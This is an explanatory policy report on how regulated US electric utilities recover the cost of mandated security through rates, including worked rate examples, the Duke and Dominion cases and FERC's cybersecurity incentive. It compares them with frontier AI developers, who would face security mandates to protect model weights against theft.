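# How regulated utilities recover security costs, and who would pay for security mandates on AI developers

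## The argument that utilities can bear security rules and AI developers cannot

Electric utilities in the United States must follow binding security rules, and many can charge their customers for the cost because a regulator takes it into account when setting their prices. Companies that train advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models instead sell in a competitive market, at whatever price customers will pay. According to one argument about AI policy, these companies would therefore have to absorb the cost of any strict security rules the government imposed, and would fight the rules or comply badly unless somebody found another way to cover the cost.

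### One rule, two bills

Suppose federal regulators gave the same order to two companies, one that owns high-voltage power lines and one that trains AI models. Each must move its most sensitive computers onto a separate network, vet everyone who can reach them, and hire outside testers to attempt a break-in every year. Suppose also that this costs each company $10 million a year. (The number is invented, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

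The power line company pays its contractors and staff, then adds the $10 million to the rate it charges for the use of its lines. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates that rate. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation*, FERC must allow recovery of "all prudently incurred costs" of complying with mandatory reliability standards. Resources for the Future's *FERC 101* lists cybersecurity among the subjects of those standards. Local electric companies that use the lines pay the higher rate and include it in the bills of homes and businesses. If two million customers share the cost equally, each pays $5 a year.

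Those customers are captive, meaning they cannot switch to another local utility. A local utility usually holds a monopoly franchise, which is the exclusive right to deliver electricity in an area in return for a duty to serve everyone there at regulated prices. Some states let customers choose who generates their power, but no state lets them choose who delivers it. Because the customers are captive, a regulator sets a cost-of-service rate, a price that covers the utility's prudent costs plus a fair return on its investment. Cost recovery means permission to collect the cost of an activity through such a rate.

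The federal and state governments share the regulation of electric utilities. States began comprehensive regulation in the early 1900s, as Smith (2016) told a House committee. In 1927 the Supreme Court held that Rhode Island could not regulate a wholesale power sale to a utility in Massachusetts, which left a gap that no single state could fill. Congress responded with the Federal Power Act of 1935. Under the resulting division, according to NASEO, the association of state energy officials, FERC regulates interstate transmission, and state commissions regulate retail rates and local distribution. FERC also oversees wholesale power sales and the reliability standards, and can impose civil penalties. It does not regulate city-owned power systems or most rural cooperatives.

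The AI company in the example is a frontier developer, one that trains models at or near the most capable level, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do. Frontier developers sell chatbot subscriptions, coding tools, and access to their models for other companies' software, usually priced by use. Business customers are very important to some of them. Anthropic has aimed products such as its programming tool Claude Code at enterprise users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*.

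This company also pays its contractors, but no agency approves a rate that reimburses it. It can raise prices and risk losing customers to a rival, cut other spending such as research, or accept a lower profit at its shareholders' expense.

The hypothetical $10 million security bill would be a minor expense for a leading AI developer. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought disappointing. The bill would be about 0.06 percent of that revenue. The argument that developers cannot bear security rules is therefore persuasive only if serious security costs far more than $10 million, or if most of the burden is not financial.

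### What a thief gets

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research institute RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense and needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which he might infer from the weights.

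A developer that keeps its weights private can refuse dangerous requests and watch for abuse. A stolen copy runs without either safeguard, so people outside the company also have a stake in its security. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* warns that stolen internal models could strengthen China's military and economy. The AI policy researcher Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that the public might never learn of a hack, and then users and national security could suffer while the company faces no direct consequences. Economists call harm that falls on people outside the decision an externality.

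Like the weights, the know-how behind the models is worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with this know-how, some of which an employee could give away in a short conversation.

RAND grades how well a developer protects its model weights by which attackers it can probably stop. A developer at security level 1 (SL1) can stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can stop professional hackers making a moderate, opportunistic effort. At SL3 it can also stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. At SL4 it can stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, and at SL5 it can stop most of the few operations that the most capable states make a top priority.

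In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a preliminary draft from a nonprofit task force, describes what it would take. The standard is meant to stop an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. A developer would keep its critical models on a network with no outside connections, in specially constructed buildings, and would vet and monitor its staff intensively. The task force wants developers to have this option by 2028 or 2029, and warns that they have to start on the buildings and hardware years ahead.

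### The argument in four premises

A security mandate is a legally binding duty to meet a security standard, with penalties for failure. The case that a mandate on frontier developers would need special funding goes like this:

1. Utilities recover the cost of mandated security from their customers.
2. Competing AI developers cannot do the same.
3. Developers therefore spend too little on security and resist mandates.
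4. A binding mandate on them therefore needs a funding mechanism.

The last of these is really the conclusion, though it brings in an assumption of its own.

The statute gives the claim about utilities solid support, but it covers only prudent costs, and Congress kept the general requirement that rates be just and reasonable, so a regulator can still refuse recovery. The records of rate cases would test the claim. It holds if utilities routinely and promptly recover nearly everything they spend on the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, the mandatory security standards for the bulk power system. It weakens if regulators refuse much of the money, if companies wait years for it, or if many of the companies under the standards have no regulated rate. The last possibility is plausible because some power plants sell at market prices, and the CIP standards apply to power generation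 as well as transmission and distribution. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes the standards' scope this way.

Whether AI developers can recover security costs depends largely on how customers respond to higher prices. Customers do have alternatives. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) suggests that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may now trail the leading private ones by quarters rather than years. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organizations have already pulled back from Claude Code because of its cost. The argument depends on how many customers would leave over a price increase of a given size, which neither source measures.

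The premise also overlooks the difference between one developer raising its security spending alone and a mandate raising costs for every developer it covers. A developer acting alone must compete with rivals that did not increase their spending. Under a mandate, developers might all raise prices together, and customers could avoid the increase only by switching to developers the mandate does not cover, such as foreign ones. Evidence about a cost increase that hit all developers at once would therefore be more relevant than evidence about one company acting alone. Some models may also never have a paying customer, which would leave no price to which the developer could add a security charge. Thiergart and colleagues expect that, as AI automates AI research, a frontier model's value will come more from work inside the company than from sales.

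Several outside observers think that AI companies' security falls short, but the reasons are harder to establish. AI Lab Watch reads the companies' published policies as plans for only SL3 or SL4 on powerful models. According to the talk summary *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, most labs had reached only SL2 or SL3. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that security lags behind the capabilities of the models that companies use internally, and Lawfare has published a similar complaint about spending on safety in general. Whether a company spends too little also depends on the benchmark, because it could spend the right amount to protect its own profits and far too little to protect everybody else.

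The usual explanation is competition. Mitch and colleagues write that labs in a race may see security as a costly constraint that slows development, and may hold back on it if they believe their peers are doing so. Brundage expects that a company that sharply tightened security on its own would slow its research and products. Both accounts are mainly about lost time, which reimbursement would not restore.

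Anthropic doesn't easily fit explanations based on a shortage of money, because it appears to have plenty of cash but very little room to slow down. By Mowshowitz's reading of its S-1, the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, the company had about $131 billion on hand. It also told investors that it would lose to rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to improve AI, and that it would slow its pace only if the whole industry did.

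Mitch and colleagues also set out the opposing case. Leading labs have the resources and expertise to protect themselves, they want to keep their intellectual property, and several have published security commitments. Some also have unusual legal duties. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation that must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose.

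Changes in a developer's funding could help show what limits its security. If security improves once the developer becomes richer or a customer offers to cover the cost, then money was the constraint. If nothing changes, the cause is more likely lost speed or harm that falls on outsiders. The claim that developers resist mandates needs separate evidence, from lobbying records and formal comments on proposed rules, and it matters whether they object to the expense, the delay or the outside control. Security executives at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft SL5 standard, which suggests that developers are not hostile to all demanding security, although the standard is voluntary and contributing to it does not imply endorsement.

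Even if developers do underspend, a mandate does not necessarily need its own funding. Governments routinely impose costs on competitive industries without funding them. Mitch and colleagues examined seven US security regimes, including rules for chemical plants, health care providers and businesses that handle payment cards. Many of the companies in those industries have no regulated price. Compliance has been uneven. When the federal health department began to audit health care organizations, it found widespread violations, which Mitch and colleagues attribute to years of reliance on self-assessment rather than a lack of funds. The most direct test would compare companies that can recover their costs with companies that cannot, under the same rule. This comparison is possible in electricity because regulated utilities and market-price power plants both follow the CIP standards.

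The history of those standards gives the funding argument some support. For years the grid's industry body ran a voluntary regime, and some companies did not fully comply. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 made the standards enforceable and also contained the cost-recovery provision. The promise of recovery may have persuaded the industry to accept enforcement. But the industry body had itself asked for stronger legal authority, so the two provisions may have been unrelated parts of one large bill.

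Developers may also need things that money alone does not buy. RAND thought SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach SL5. Evidence that a lack of expertise, vetting powers or secure hardware holds developers back more than a lack of money would count against funding alone as a remedy.

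### Who pays, who bears the cost and who benefits

People use the word "pay" loosely in this debate. The payer, the bearer and the beneficiary of security spending can be three different groups. The payer settles the contractor's invoice, the bearer ends up poorer once prices, wages and profits have adjusted, and the beneficiary gains from the spending.

In the example, both companies pay the same amount, and the utility is no richer or more public-spirited than the AI developer, but it has permission to recover the cost from its customers. Economists call the share of a cost increase that reaches customers as a higher price "pass-through". For the utility, pass-through is close to complete if the regulator agrees. For the developer, no rate schedule shows how much is passed through, and the rest of the cost falls on shareholders, employees or suppliers. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s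 IPO will be huge—and risky* lists higher security costs among the ways that AI risks could reach investors, which assumes that shareholders would bear at least some of those costs.

Utilities and AI developers differ more in whom their security protects than in who pays for it. Electricity customers rely on the grid, so the people who pay for its security are largely the people it protects. The overlap is imperfect because a poorly defended utility can endanger its neighbors, whose customers pay it nothing. The overlap is much weaker for AI, since someone harmed by an attack made with a stolen model may never have bought anything from its developer. Charging AI customers for security would make them pay to protect everyone else. With taxpayer funding, the public would pay for its own protection, but also for guarding a private company's trade secrets.

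A utility's shareholders can also profit from security spending, because the regulator normally adds security equipment to the investment on which the company may earn a return. Since a larger purchase can mean a larger profit, the utility has less reason to skimp, but it also has a reason to choose expensive equipment over a cheaper fix that works as well. A scheme that paid AI developers on the same terms would reward them for buying security equipment whether or not it kept intruders out.

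## How a regulated rate recovers the cost of a security rule

A utility can profit from buying security equipment but usually not from paying for security training, because regulators treat the two costs differently when they set prices. They start by deciding how much money the company may collect in a year. This total is the revenue requirement, and the formula for it is:

Revenue requirement = operating expenses + depreciation + taxes + (rate of return × rate base)

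Operating expenses are the costs of running the business for the year, such as wages, training and software subscriptions. Depreciation spreads the price of long-lived equipment over its useful life, so a $10,000 server that lasts five years adds $2,000 a year. Taxes include the income tax on the company's profit. The rate base, on which the utility may earn a return, is the price of its equipment minus the depreciation to date.

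The rate of return pays interest to the lenders and profit to the shareholders whose money bought the equipment. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025), a study of four decades of US rate cases, reports that utilities typically raise about half their capital from each group. The regulator sets the shareholders' profit rate, called the return on equity (ROE), and combines it with the interest rate on the debt to get the rate of return.

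An expense earns no return because customers repay it in roughly the same year the company incurs it. Investors pay for equipment up front, and customers repay them over many years. The return compensates investors for being unable to invest that money elsewhere in the meantime.

Utilities earn no return on much of their security spending because it counts as an expense rather than a capital investment. FERC observed in *Incentives for Advanced Cybersecurity Investment* (2023), better known as Order No. 893, that expenses make up a large part of many cybersecurity investments. Its examples of these expenses include assessments, monitoring, training and cloud computing. Companies also now subscribe to software they would once have bought, which turns a capital investment into an expense.

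### A $40 million example

Suppose a new rule requires a utility with one million customers to buy $40 million of equipment that lasts ten years and spend another $6 million a year on staff and services. The regulator allows a return of 9 percent. Leaving taxes aside, the utility may collect $6 million for staff and services, $4 million for depreciation (a tenth of the purchase price) and $3.6 million for the return (9 percent of $40 million). The rule therefore adds $13.6 million to the first year's revenue requirement, or about $1.13 a month for each customer.

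By the second year customers have repaid $4 million of the purchase, and the rate base is down to $36 million. The return falls to $3.24 million and the total to $13.24 million. The total keeps falling each year until customers have paid off the equipment.

| Year | Rate base | Expenses | Depreciation | Return | Total | Per customer per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40m | $6m | $4m | $3.60m | $13.60m | $1.13 |
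| 2 | $36m | $6m | $4m | $3.24m | $13.24m | $1.10 |
| 5 | $24m | $6m | $4m | $2.16m | $12.16m | $1.01 |
| 10 | $4m | $6m | $4m | $0.36m | $10.36m | $0.86 |

Over the ten years, customers pay $119.8 million, of which $19.8 million is return. Only part of the return is profit. If lenders supplied half the money at 7 percent interest and the regulator set an ROE of 11 percent on the other half, lenders would receive $1.4 million of the first year's return and shareholders would receive $2.2 million.

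The regulator could instead treat the $40 million as an expense. Customers would then pay $3.83 a month in the first year and 50 cents a month afterwards. They would save the $19.8 million, but the first year's customers would pay for equipment that protects everyone who moves into the area over the next nine years.

The example assumes that the equipment works from the day the utility pays for it. Regulators traditionally keep an asset out of rates until it is "used and useful", as FERC's *Order Granting Accounting Request* (2019) explains, so customers do not pay for a half-built project. Because investors' money is tied up in the meantime, FERC lets the company add its financing costs to the price of the asset, as an "allowance for funds used during construction". If the utility in the example spent its $40 million a full year before the equipment was ready, it would add $3.6 million in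 financing costs, at 9 percent, and start with a rate base of $43.6 million. The first year's total would be about $14.3 million.

### The legal basis for recovery

The Federal Power Act requires rates to be "just and reasonable," and state commissions apply similar standards. The requirement protects customers from excessive rates. It also protects investors, because the Constitution bars the government from taking property without fair compensation, and a rate set too low can amount to a taking.

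Two Supreme Court cases define what investors can expect. In *Bluefield Water Works v. Public Service Commission* (1923), the Court ruled that West Virginia had set a water company's rates too low. It held that a utility is entitled to a return similar to that of businesses with comparable risks, but not to the profits of a speculative venture. In *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944), the Court upheld a federal order that cut a gas company's rates. The Court considered the overall result more than the method of calculation, asking whether the company could stay financially sound, keep its credit and attract capital.

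These cases protect the company's overall return but don't guarantee recovery of any particular cost. In *Duquesne Light v. Barasch* (1989), the Court let Pennsylvania exclude the cost of cancelled power plants from rates, even though the utilities had spent the money prudently. A right to recover the cost of complying with a particular security rule therefore has to come from a statute or the regulator's own policy.

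The regulator also has to find that the cost was prudent. In a prudence review, it asks whether the cost was reasonable given what the utility knew when it spent the money. A later break-in, or the absence of one, does not prove whether the company chose its defenses well.

On September 14, 2001, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington, FERC assured electric, gas and oil companies in *Extraordinary Expenditures Necessary to Safeguard National Energy Supplies* (2001) that it would approve applications to recover prudent costs of extra protection. It was concerned about companies with frozen or indexed rates, which could not simply raise their prices when their costs went up, and it invited them to propose a surcharge. It also promised to give these applications its highest priority, according to its *Notice of Inquiry and Guidance for Filings in the Interim* (2002). No mandatory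 security standards for the grid existed yet, so the promise covered spending that companies chose to make in response to the threat.

Congress made a narrower promise of cost recovery in 2005. Section 219(b)(4)(A) of the Federal Power Act, in the U.S. Code, covers only prudent costs "necessary to comply with mandatory reliability standards". FERC repeated both that promise and the requirement that rates be just and reasonable in its regulations, which are published in the eCFR.

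A utility that goes beyond the CIP standards therefore cannot use this clause to recover the extra cost, though it can still seek recovery under the ordinary rules. Section 219 also deals with interstate transmission, so it does not govern what a state commission includes in a local electric rate.

### From a CIP standard to a monthly bill

Suppose FERC approves a new CIP standard that requires better monitoring of the computers in grid control centers. The utility buys the monitoring equipment and records its cost as construction in progress. Once the equipment is in service, the utility moves the cost to an account for working plant and begins to charge depreciation and a return. It records the wages of the analysts who do the monitoring as an expense.

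The company next has to work out which customers should pay, and this determines which regulator is in charge. The U.S. Code's *Regulation of Electric Utility Companies Engaged in Interstate Commerce* generally leaves power plants themselves, like local distribution, outside FERC's authority. The reliability standards also exclude local distribution, because the U.S. Code's *Electric reliability* section defines the bulk power system as the transmission network and the generation needed to keep it reliable. Security equipment at a neighborhood substation is therefore mostly a matter for the state, and often no CIP standard requires it.

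Many security systems serve the whole company. In Order No. 893, FERC noted that transmission customers pay a portion of such shared costs, typically based on the share of wages and salaries that goes to transmission work. If that share were 15 percent, $2.04 million of the $13.6 million in the example would go into the federal transmission rate. The other $11.56 million would be allocated to local distribution and generation, and most of it would need a state commission's approval.

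The federal share can reach households through a local utility that buys transmission service or wholesale power at the FERC rate and passes the cost on to its customers. Under *Nantahala Power and Light v. Thornburg* (1986), a state cannot block this by treating the federal rate as unreasonably high. Many utilities, however, own both the transmission lines and the local network and sell electricity and delivery together. The state commission usually sets the whole price for their retail customers, including the part that pays for transmission equipment.

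State commissions set most retail rates in a general rate case, a formal review of all of a utility's costs. Investor-owned utilities go through these cases. *Cost of Service Regulation of Electricity Distribution Services in the U.S.* (Joskow and Schmalensee, 2024) notes that about three quarters of US electricity customers buy from such utilities. The utility presents its costs for a "test year", a 12-month period in the past or the future, and consumer advocates and large customers can dispute them. The commission then decides which costs are prudent, picks a return on equity (ROE) and sets prices that normally stay in place until the next case.

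Because the price is fixed between rate cases, the utility can collect more or less than its actual cost. If the test year matches year one of the example and the next case comes three years later, the utility keeps collecting $13.6 million a year while its cost falls to $13.24 million and then $12.88 million, a gain of about $1.1 million if nothing else changes. But if the security rule takes effect just after the test year, the utility may collect nothing for it until the next case.

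A formula rate largely avoids this delay. The regulator approves the formula once, and the company enters new figures from its accounts every year. Customers can challenge the figures, but the company does not need a new rate case for every purchase. Many transmission owners charge FERC-approved formula rates, which let them recover transmission-related CIP costs almost automatically.

A rider is a separate charge that a utility can adjust between general rate cases, usually for one type of cost. The surcharge that FERC offered in 2001 would have worked this way. The Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission's *Order of the Commission* (2026) covers a current example, though for economic development projects rather than security. In April 2026 Duke Energy Indiana asked to adjust a rider for investments in its grid, and to defer 20 percent of the approved costs until its next general rate case.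 This split lets the company recover most of the money quickly and leaves the rest for the fuller review.

### What Duke and Dominion spent

When FERC was writing Order No. 893, it received comments from the Transmission Access Policy Study Group (TAPS), which represents utilities that depend on other companies' transmission lines. According to FERC's summary, TAPS cited more than $137 million of investment by Duke Energy and $910.3 million that Dominion Energy Virginia had permission to spend over ten years to show that cybersecurity investments were not small. Both figures come from real cases, but neither measures the cost of complying with the CIP standards.

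Duke planned to spend the $137 million over 36 to 42 months on cybersecurity for its power plants, transmission lines and local networks in several states. The company based the program on a voluntary federal cybersecurity framework. It told FERC that it would not use any of the program's hardware or software to demonstrate compliance with the CIP standards, although the program might support that work. The guarantee in section 219 was therefore largely irrelevant to this spending.

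Duke's wholesale and transmission customers already paid formula rates that would include the cost of the security program, so Duke did not ask FERC for permission to recover it. Duke wanted to treat the whole program as one project so that it could keep adding financing costs until the last part was ready. It argued that the parts offered no protection until they all worked together, and compared them to transmission towers, which are useless without wires.

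North Carolina Electric Membership Corporation, a wholesale customer of Duke, objected. It pointed out that some of the equipment would take only 15 to 30 days to install at each site, and argued that this equipment should go into rates as soon as it was ready. It estimated that Duke's method would add $590,000 to its own bills over 14 years. The advocacy group Public Citizen asked why customers rather than shareholders should pay for the program at all.

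FERC sided with Duke two to one in December 2019. It relied on Duke's statement that the parts depended on one another, and kept the right to check the accounts later. It declined to consider Public Citizen's question because the case was only about accounting. Commissioner Glick (2019) wrote in dissent that the decision let Duke inflate the cost of the program and earn a return on the inflated amount. He argued that Duke could already recover its financing costs in full, and that the importance of cybersecurity did not justify relaxing the accounting rules.

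Duke's formula rates made recovery so routine that the dispute was about how much extra the company could add. This supports the claim that utilities can pass on security costs, at least in federal rates. Duke could do so even for spending that no standard required. But nobody in this case examined whether the $137 million was well spent.

TAPS described Dominion's case less accurately. Dominion asked Virginia to approve the first three years of a ten-year plan to modernize its local grid in the state. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2019) puts the combined ten-year cost of security and telecommunications, including financing, at $910.3 million, of which $803.4 million was for telecommunications and only $106.9 million for cyber and physical security.

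The commission approved only the three-year portion, at most $154.5 million, including $35.2 million for security. It also excluded any spending that served only the parts of the plan it had rejected. Dominion had to apply again for the next phase, which the Virginia State Corporation Commission decided separately in its *Final Order* (2022). Quoting $910.3 million as Dominion's approved security budget therefore overstates the approved amount by a factor of about 26.

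In the Virginia case, the commission viewed Dominion's security proposals more favorably than most of the company's other proposed spending. The first three years of the full plan would have cost customers about $1.5 billion. The commission rejected roughly nine tenths of that spending, which was for smart meters, automated grid devices and work to strengthen the lines, because Dominion had not shown that the costs were reasonable and prudent. It called the security proposals "well-conceived, well-supported and cost-effective". No party had opposed them, so the commission did not have to decide between competing experts.

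The Virginia State Corporation Commission reviewed the costs before Dominion spent the money. A finding of prudence "in large measure commits ratepayers to footing the bill", the commission wrote, because a regulator can hardly refuse the same cost later. Advance approval gives the utility more certainty, but the commission has to rely on estimates.

### How regulators judge a security cost

Utility regulators have to decide whether a particular firewall or monitoring service is worth the price. This is hard because few of them are security specialists, and the benefit of a good defense is an attack that fails or never happens. NARUC, the association of state utility regulators, describes rate reviews as where regulators check a utility's spending on people, processes and technology.

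NARUC published detailed guidance on this in *Evaluating the Prudency of Cybersecurity Investments* (Ragazzi, Stefanini and colleagues, 2020). It commissioned the guidance for regulators in Armenia, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine, but encouraged American regulators to use it too. The guidance argues that a regulator has to make sure cybersecurity spending is "reasonable, prudent, and effective". Effectiveness is a demanding test, because a company can pay a fair price for equipment that does little good.

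The method that Ragazzi and colleagues propose starts with a list of the costs and an order of priority for the systems that need protection. The regulator and the utility then estimate the technical effects of an attack, put a monetary value on the damage, and compare it with the cost of prevention. They also provide estimated security costs for a typical 380-megawatt power unit and for a company that operates a transmission network. A regulator can check a proposal against these figures to see whether it looks too expensive, though costs from one system may not apply well to another.

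The guidelines divide measures of effectiveness into outputs, outcomes and impacts. For a training program, the output might be the number of employees who attended, the outcome might be that fewer of them click on malicious links, and the impact might be fewer or shorter outages. Outputs are easy to count but are the least informative about security. Ragazzi and colleagues also warn that many separate security measurements are difficult to combine into one meaningful score.

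A regulator can organize the review under cost-of-service regulation in several ways, from checking compliance to a more participatory process with the utility. A compliance check suits a regulator with little expertise, and it fits the CIP standards well because someone else has already decided what the utility must do. The regulator still has to ask whether the utility could have met the standard more cheaply. With voluntary programs such as Duke's, it also has to ask whether the utility should have bought the equipment at all.

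The Virginia State Corporation Commission relied on something simpler, the quality of the evidence. It complained that Dominion's plan generally lacked detail and that the company had not yet chosen vendors for a new customer information system. Even for the security budget, a company witness could not separate out the smart meter costs. The commission told Dominion to track its approved spending separately so that commission staff could audit it.

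### Does a return on capital encourage overspending?

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson argued that this form of regulation gives companies a reason to buy too much equipment. Suppose *s* is the return that the regulator allows, *r* is the return that investors actually need, and *K* is the rate base. After paying its expenses and depreciation, the company collects *s* × *K*. Its investors need *r* × *K*. The difference is extra profit for the shareholders:

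Extra profit = (*s* − *r*) × *K*

The company gains from every dollar it adds to the rate base if *s* is higher than *r*, breaks even if the two are equal, and loses if *s* is lower.

In the $40 million example, shareholders earned 11 percent on their half of the money. If they would have accepted 9 percent, the company's true cost of capital was 8 percent rather than 9, and the purchase earns them $400,000 more than they required in the first year. If a contractor offered the same protection for $5 million a year, customers would pay $50 million over ten years instead of $59.8 million for the equipment and the return on it. The utility would earn nothing on the contract, so it has a reason to prefer the equipment.

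The argument depends on regulators being too generous, and there is good evidence that they have been. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis compared the ROE that regulators approved with several estimates of what shareholders needed. Using a standard financial model, they found that the approved ROE exceeded the needed return by one to five percentage points over the past three decades. Utilities also waited longer to file a new rate case when their approved return was favorable, so returns rose quickly when the cost of capital went up and fell slowly when it came down.

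They then examined whether the same utilities owned more equipment when the gap was wider. In the 2025 version of the study, one extra percentage point of ROE was associated with 3 to 4 percent more capital. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2026), in *Rate of return regulation revisited*, widened the range to 2 to 4 percent. This is evidence for the Averch-Johnson effect, but it is not conclusive, because the researchers compared each utility with itself over time and something else could have changed both its returns and its investment. They tried methods of isolating the cause but rejected them.

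The effect also costs customers less than the high return itself. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that excessive returns cost US consumers about $7 billion a year. In the 2025 version, they attribute the large majority of this to overpayment on the capital that utilities own, and relatively little to extra equipment. They also point out that utilities have reasons to invest too little, including slow permits and market power, so overpaying investors may offset some underinvestment, though at a high price.

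Older evidence for the effect was weaker, partly because many economists measured the wrong return. In *A Note on Allowed and Realized Rates of Return*, Rothwell and Eastman found that almost all the tests had used the return utilities earned instead of the return regulators allowed, which utilities did not earn after 1974. They also found that the allowed return fell below the cost of capital after 1979. The theory predicts too little investment under those conditions, so the direction of the bias depends on the period.

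Neither study looked at security equipment separately. A regulator can also limit the problem by asking for cheaper alternatives in a prudence review, although automatic formula rates give it fewer chances to do so. In security, the bias may affect what a utility buys more than how much it spends. A utility can earn a return on new detection hardware, but not usually on the analysts who respond to its alarms. If it buys the hardware and spends less on analysts, it may end up with higher costs and poor protection. FERC's cybersecurity incentive partly addresses this by letting utilities earn a return on some expenses.

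## What the federal rate incentive for cybersecurity pays for

A rate incentive lets a utility earn money on its security spending in addition to recovering the cost. Suppose a utility pays an outside firm $3 million to watch its networks for intruders. Customers would ordinarily repay this expense in roughly the same year. Under the federal cybersecurity incentive, the utility can instead collect the $3 million over five years and earn a return on whatever customers still owe.

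The incentive covers only security measures that no law requires. Utilities pay to meet the mandatory CIP standards through ordinary cost recovery. In a review of its incentives for transmission lines, FERC reasoned that it did not need to offer companies more money to keep the grid adequately reliable, because they must meet the reliability standards anyway and can recover the cost.

### From a first proposal to Order No. 893

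FERC had considered rewarding voluntary security spending before Congress told it to. In December 2020, it proposed a higher return on equity (ROE) for such investments, with one route based on the CIP standards and another on the voluntary security framework of NIST, the US standards agency. It later withdrew this proposal and started again under a new law.

The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, signed in November 2021, added section 219A to the Federal Power Act and ordered FERC to create rate incentives for two activities. One is investment in "advanced cybersecurity technology", which Congress defined to include services as well as equipment. The other is participation in programs in which companies and the government share information about threats. Congress kept the requirement that rates be just and reasonable, and it let a utility apply for the incentive without reopening the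 rest of its rates.

In September 2022 FERC proposed giving utilities a higher return on equity for security equipment and a return on some security expenses. According to RTO Insider's trade news page *cybersecurity incentives*, FERC made the proposal "reluctantly". When FERC adopted Order No. 893 in April 2023, it kept only the return on expenses.

### What a utility has to show

An applicant needs a cost-based rate on file with FERC, or a plan to file one. Some city-owned systems and cooperatives meet this condition, but power producers that sell at market prices generally do not.

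The applicant must then show that its spending will "materially" improve its cybersecurity. FERC judges this against outside sources, including NIST's catalog of security controls and specific recommendations from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, objected that the test was subjective and that Congress had not asked for it. FERC replied that without such a test, any voluntary purchase could earn the incentive even if it did not improve security.

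Ohio's official advocate for utility customers wanted a stricter test that required measurable benefits to exceed the cost. FERC refused because the benefits of preventing an attack are hard to measure. It also declined to check afterwards whether each investment had worked. Utilities file annual reports on what they spent, which let FERC confirm that a utility bought a service but not whether the service prevented any attacks.

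The spending must also be voluntary. FERC excluded anything that a reliability standard or a federal, state or local law requires, and measures a company takes to satisfy a merger condition or settle a dispute. A senior official must attest that the spending is not mandatory.

It can be hard to tell whether a purchase goes beyond what the CIP standards require. NERC, the industry body that writes the standards, pointed out that they prescribe results rather than particular products, so a utility may use a product to comply even though no standard mentions it. FERC decided that spending to comply with a standard already in force does not qualify for the incentive, but that the extra cost of going further can. For example, if a $2 million monitoring contract would satisfy the standard and the utility signs a $2.6 million contract with wider coverage, it can seek the incentive on the extra $600,000.

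Finally, the spending has to be new. A utility generally cannot claim the incentive for something it began more than three months before applying. Training staff to use a new security system may qualify, but the basic course that everyone takes each year may not.

FERC tried to simplify the process with a list of prequalified investments, which it presumes will improve security. It put two items on the list:

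- **The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP).** Utilities and the federal government use it to exchange information about threats, some of it classified.
- **Internal network security monitoring.** This looks for intruders who have already got past a company's outer defenses.

Companies and trade groups suggested many additions to the list. FERC rejected them because it wanted to be confident that a listed item would help every utility, and it found the evidence too weak or the proposals too vague. For example, it rejected private wireless and fiber networks because a private network does not necessarily encrypt its traffic.

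A utility can still be denied the incentive for an item on the list. Opponents can argue that the item would not help that particular utility, and the utility must show that the spending is voluntary and that the resulting rate is just and reasonable.

FERC decides case by case on any measure not on the list. The utility must describe its existing defenses and prove that the new measure would improve them, with no presumption in its favor. FERC gives the example of a company that improves its data backups after a federal agency recommends this in a public alert. Michigan's utility regulator opposed case-by-case review, arguing that if a measure materially improves security, FERC should consider making it a CIP requirement.

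### What a $3 million expense earns

The incentive lets a utility treat an expense as a regulatory asset, which means the utility defers the expense and collects it over several years. The uncollected balance goes into the rate base and earns a return. In the table, the utility collects its $3 million over five years and earns 9 percent on each year's opening balance. Shareholders finance half the balance and earn 10 percent on it. The table leaves out taxes.

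| Year | Opening balance | Customers repay | Return | Shareholders' part of the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.0m | $0.6m | $0.270m | $0.150m |
| 2 | $2.4m | $0.6m | $0.216m | $0.120m |
| 3 | $1.8m | $0.6m | $0.162m | $0.090m |
| 4 | $1.2m | $0.6m | $0.108m | $0.060m |
| 5 | $0.6m | $0.6m | $0.054m | $0.030m |
| Total | | $3.0m | $0.81m | $0.45m |

Customers pay $3.81 million instead of $3 million. Ohio's consumer advocate opposed the incentive because of this extra cost. FERC answered that customers also gain from paying later, since they can use the money in the meantime. That argument works for a customer who would otherwise borrow at 9 percent or more, but a household with savings in a bank account probably loses money.

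Public power companies and a group of California agencies wanted to limit the incentive to half of each expense. FERC refused because many of these expenses are so small that half might not motivate anyone.

A utility can defer the expenses it incurs in the first five years after FERC approves its application, and it can spread each year's expenses over up to five years. If it spent $3 million a year for five years, the total return would be $4.05 million, of which shareholders would receive $2.25 million. Customers might not finish repaying the money until about ten years after approval.

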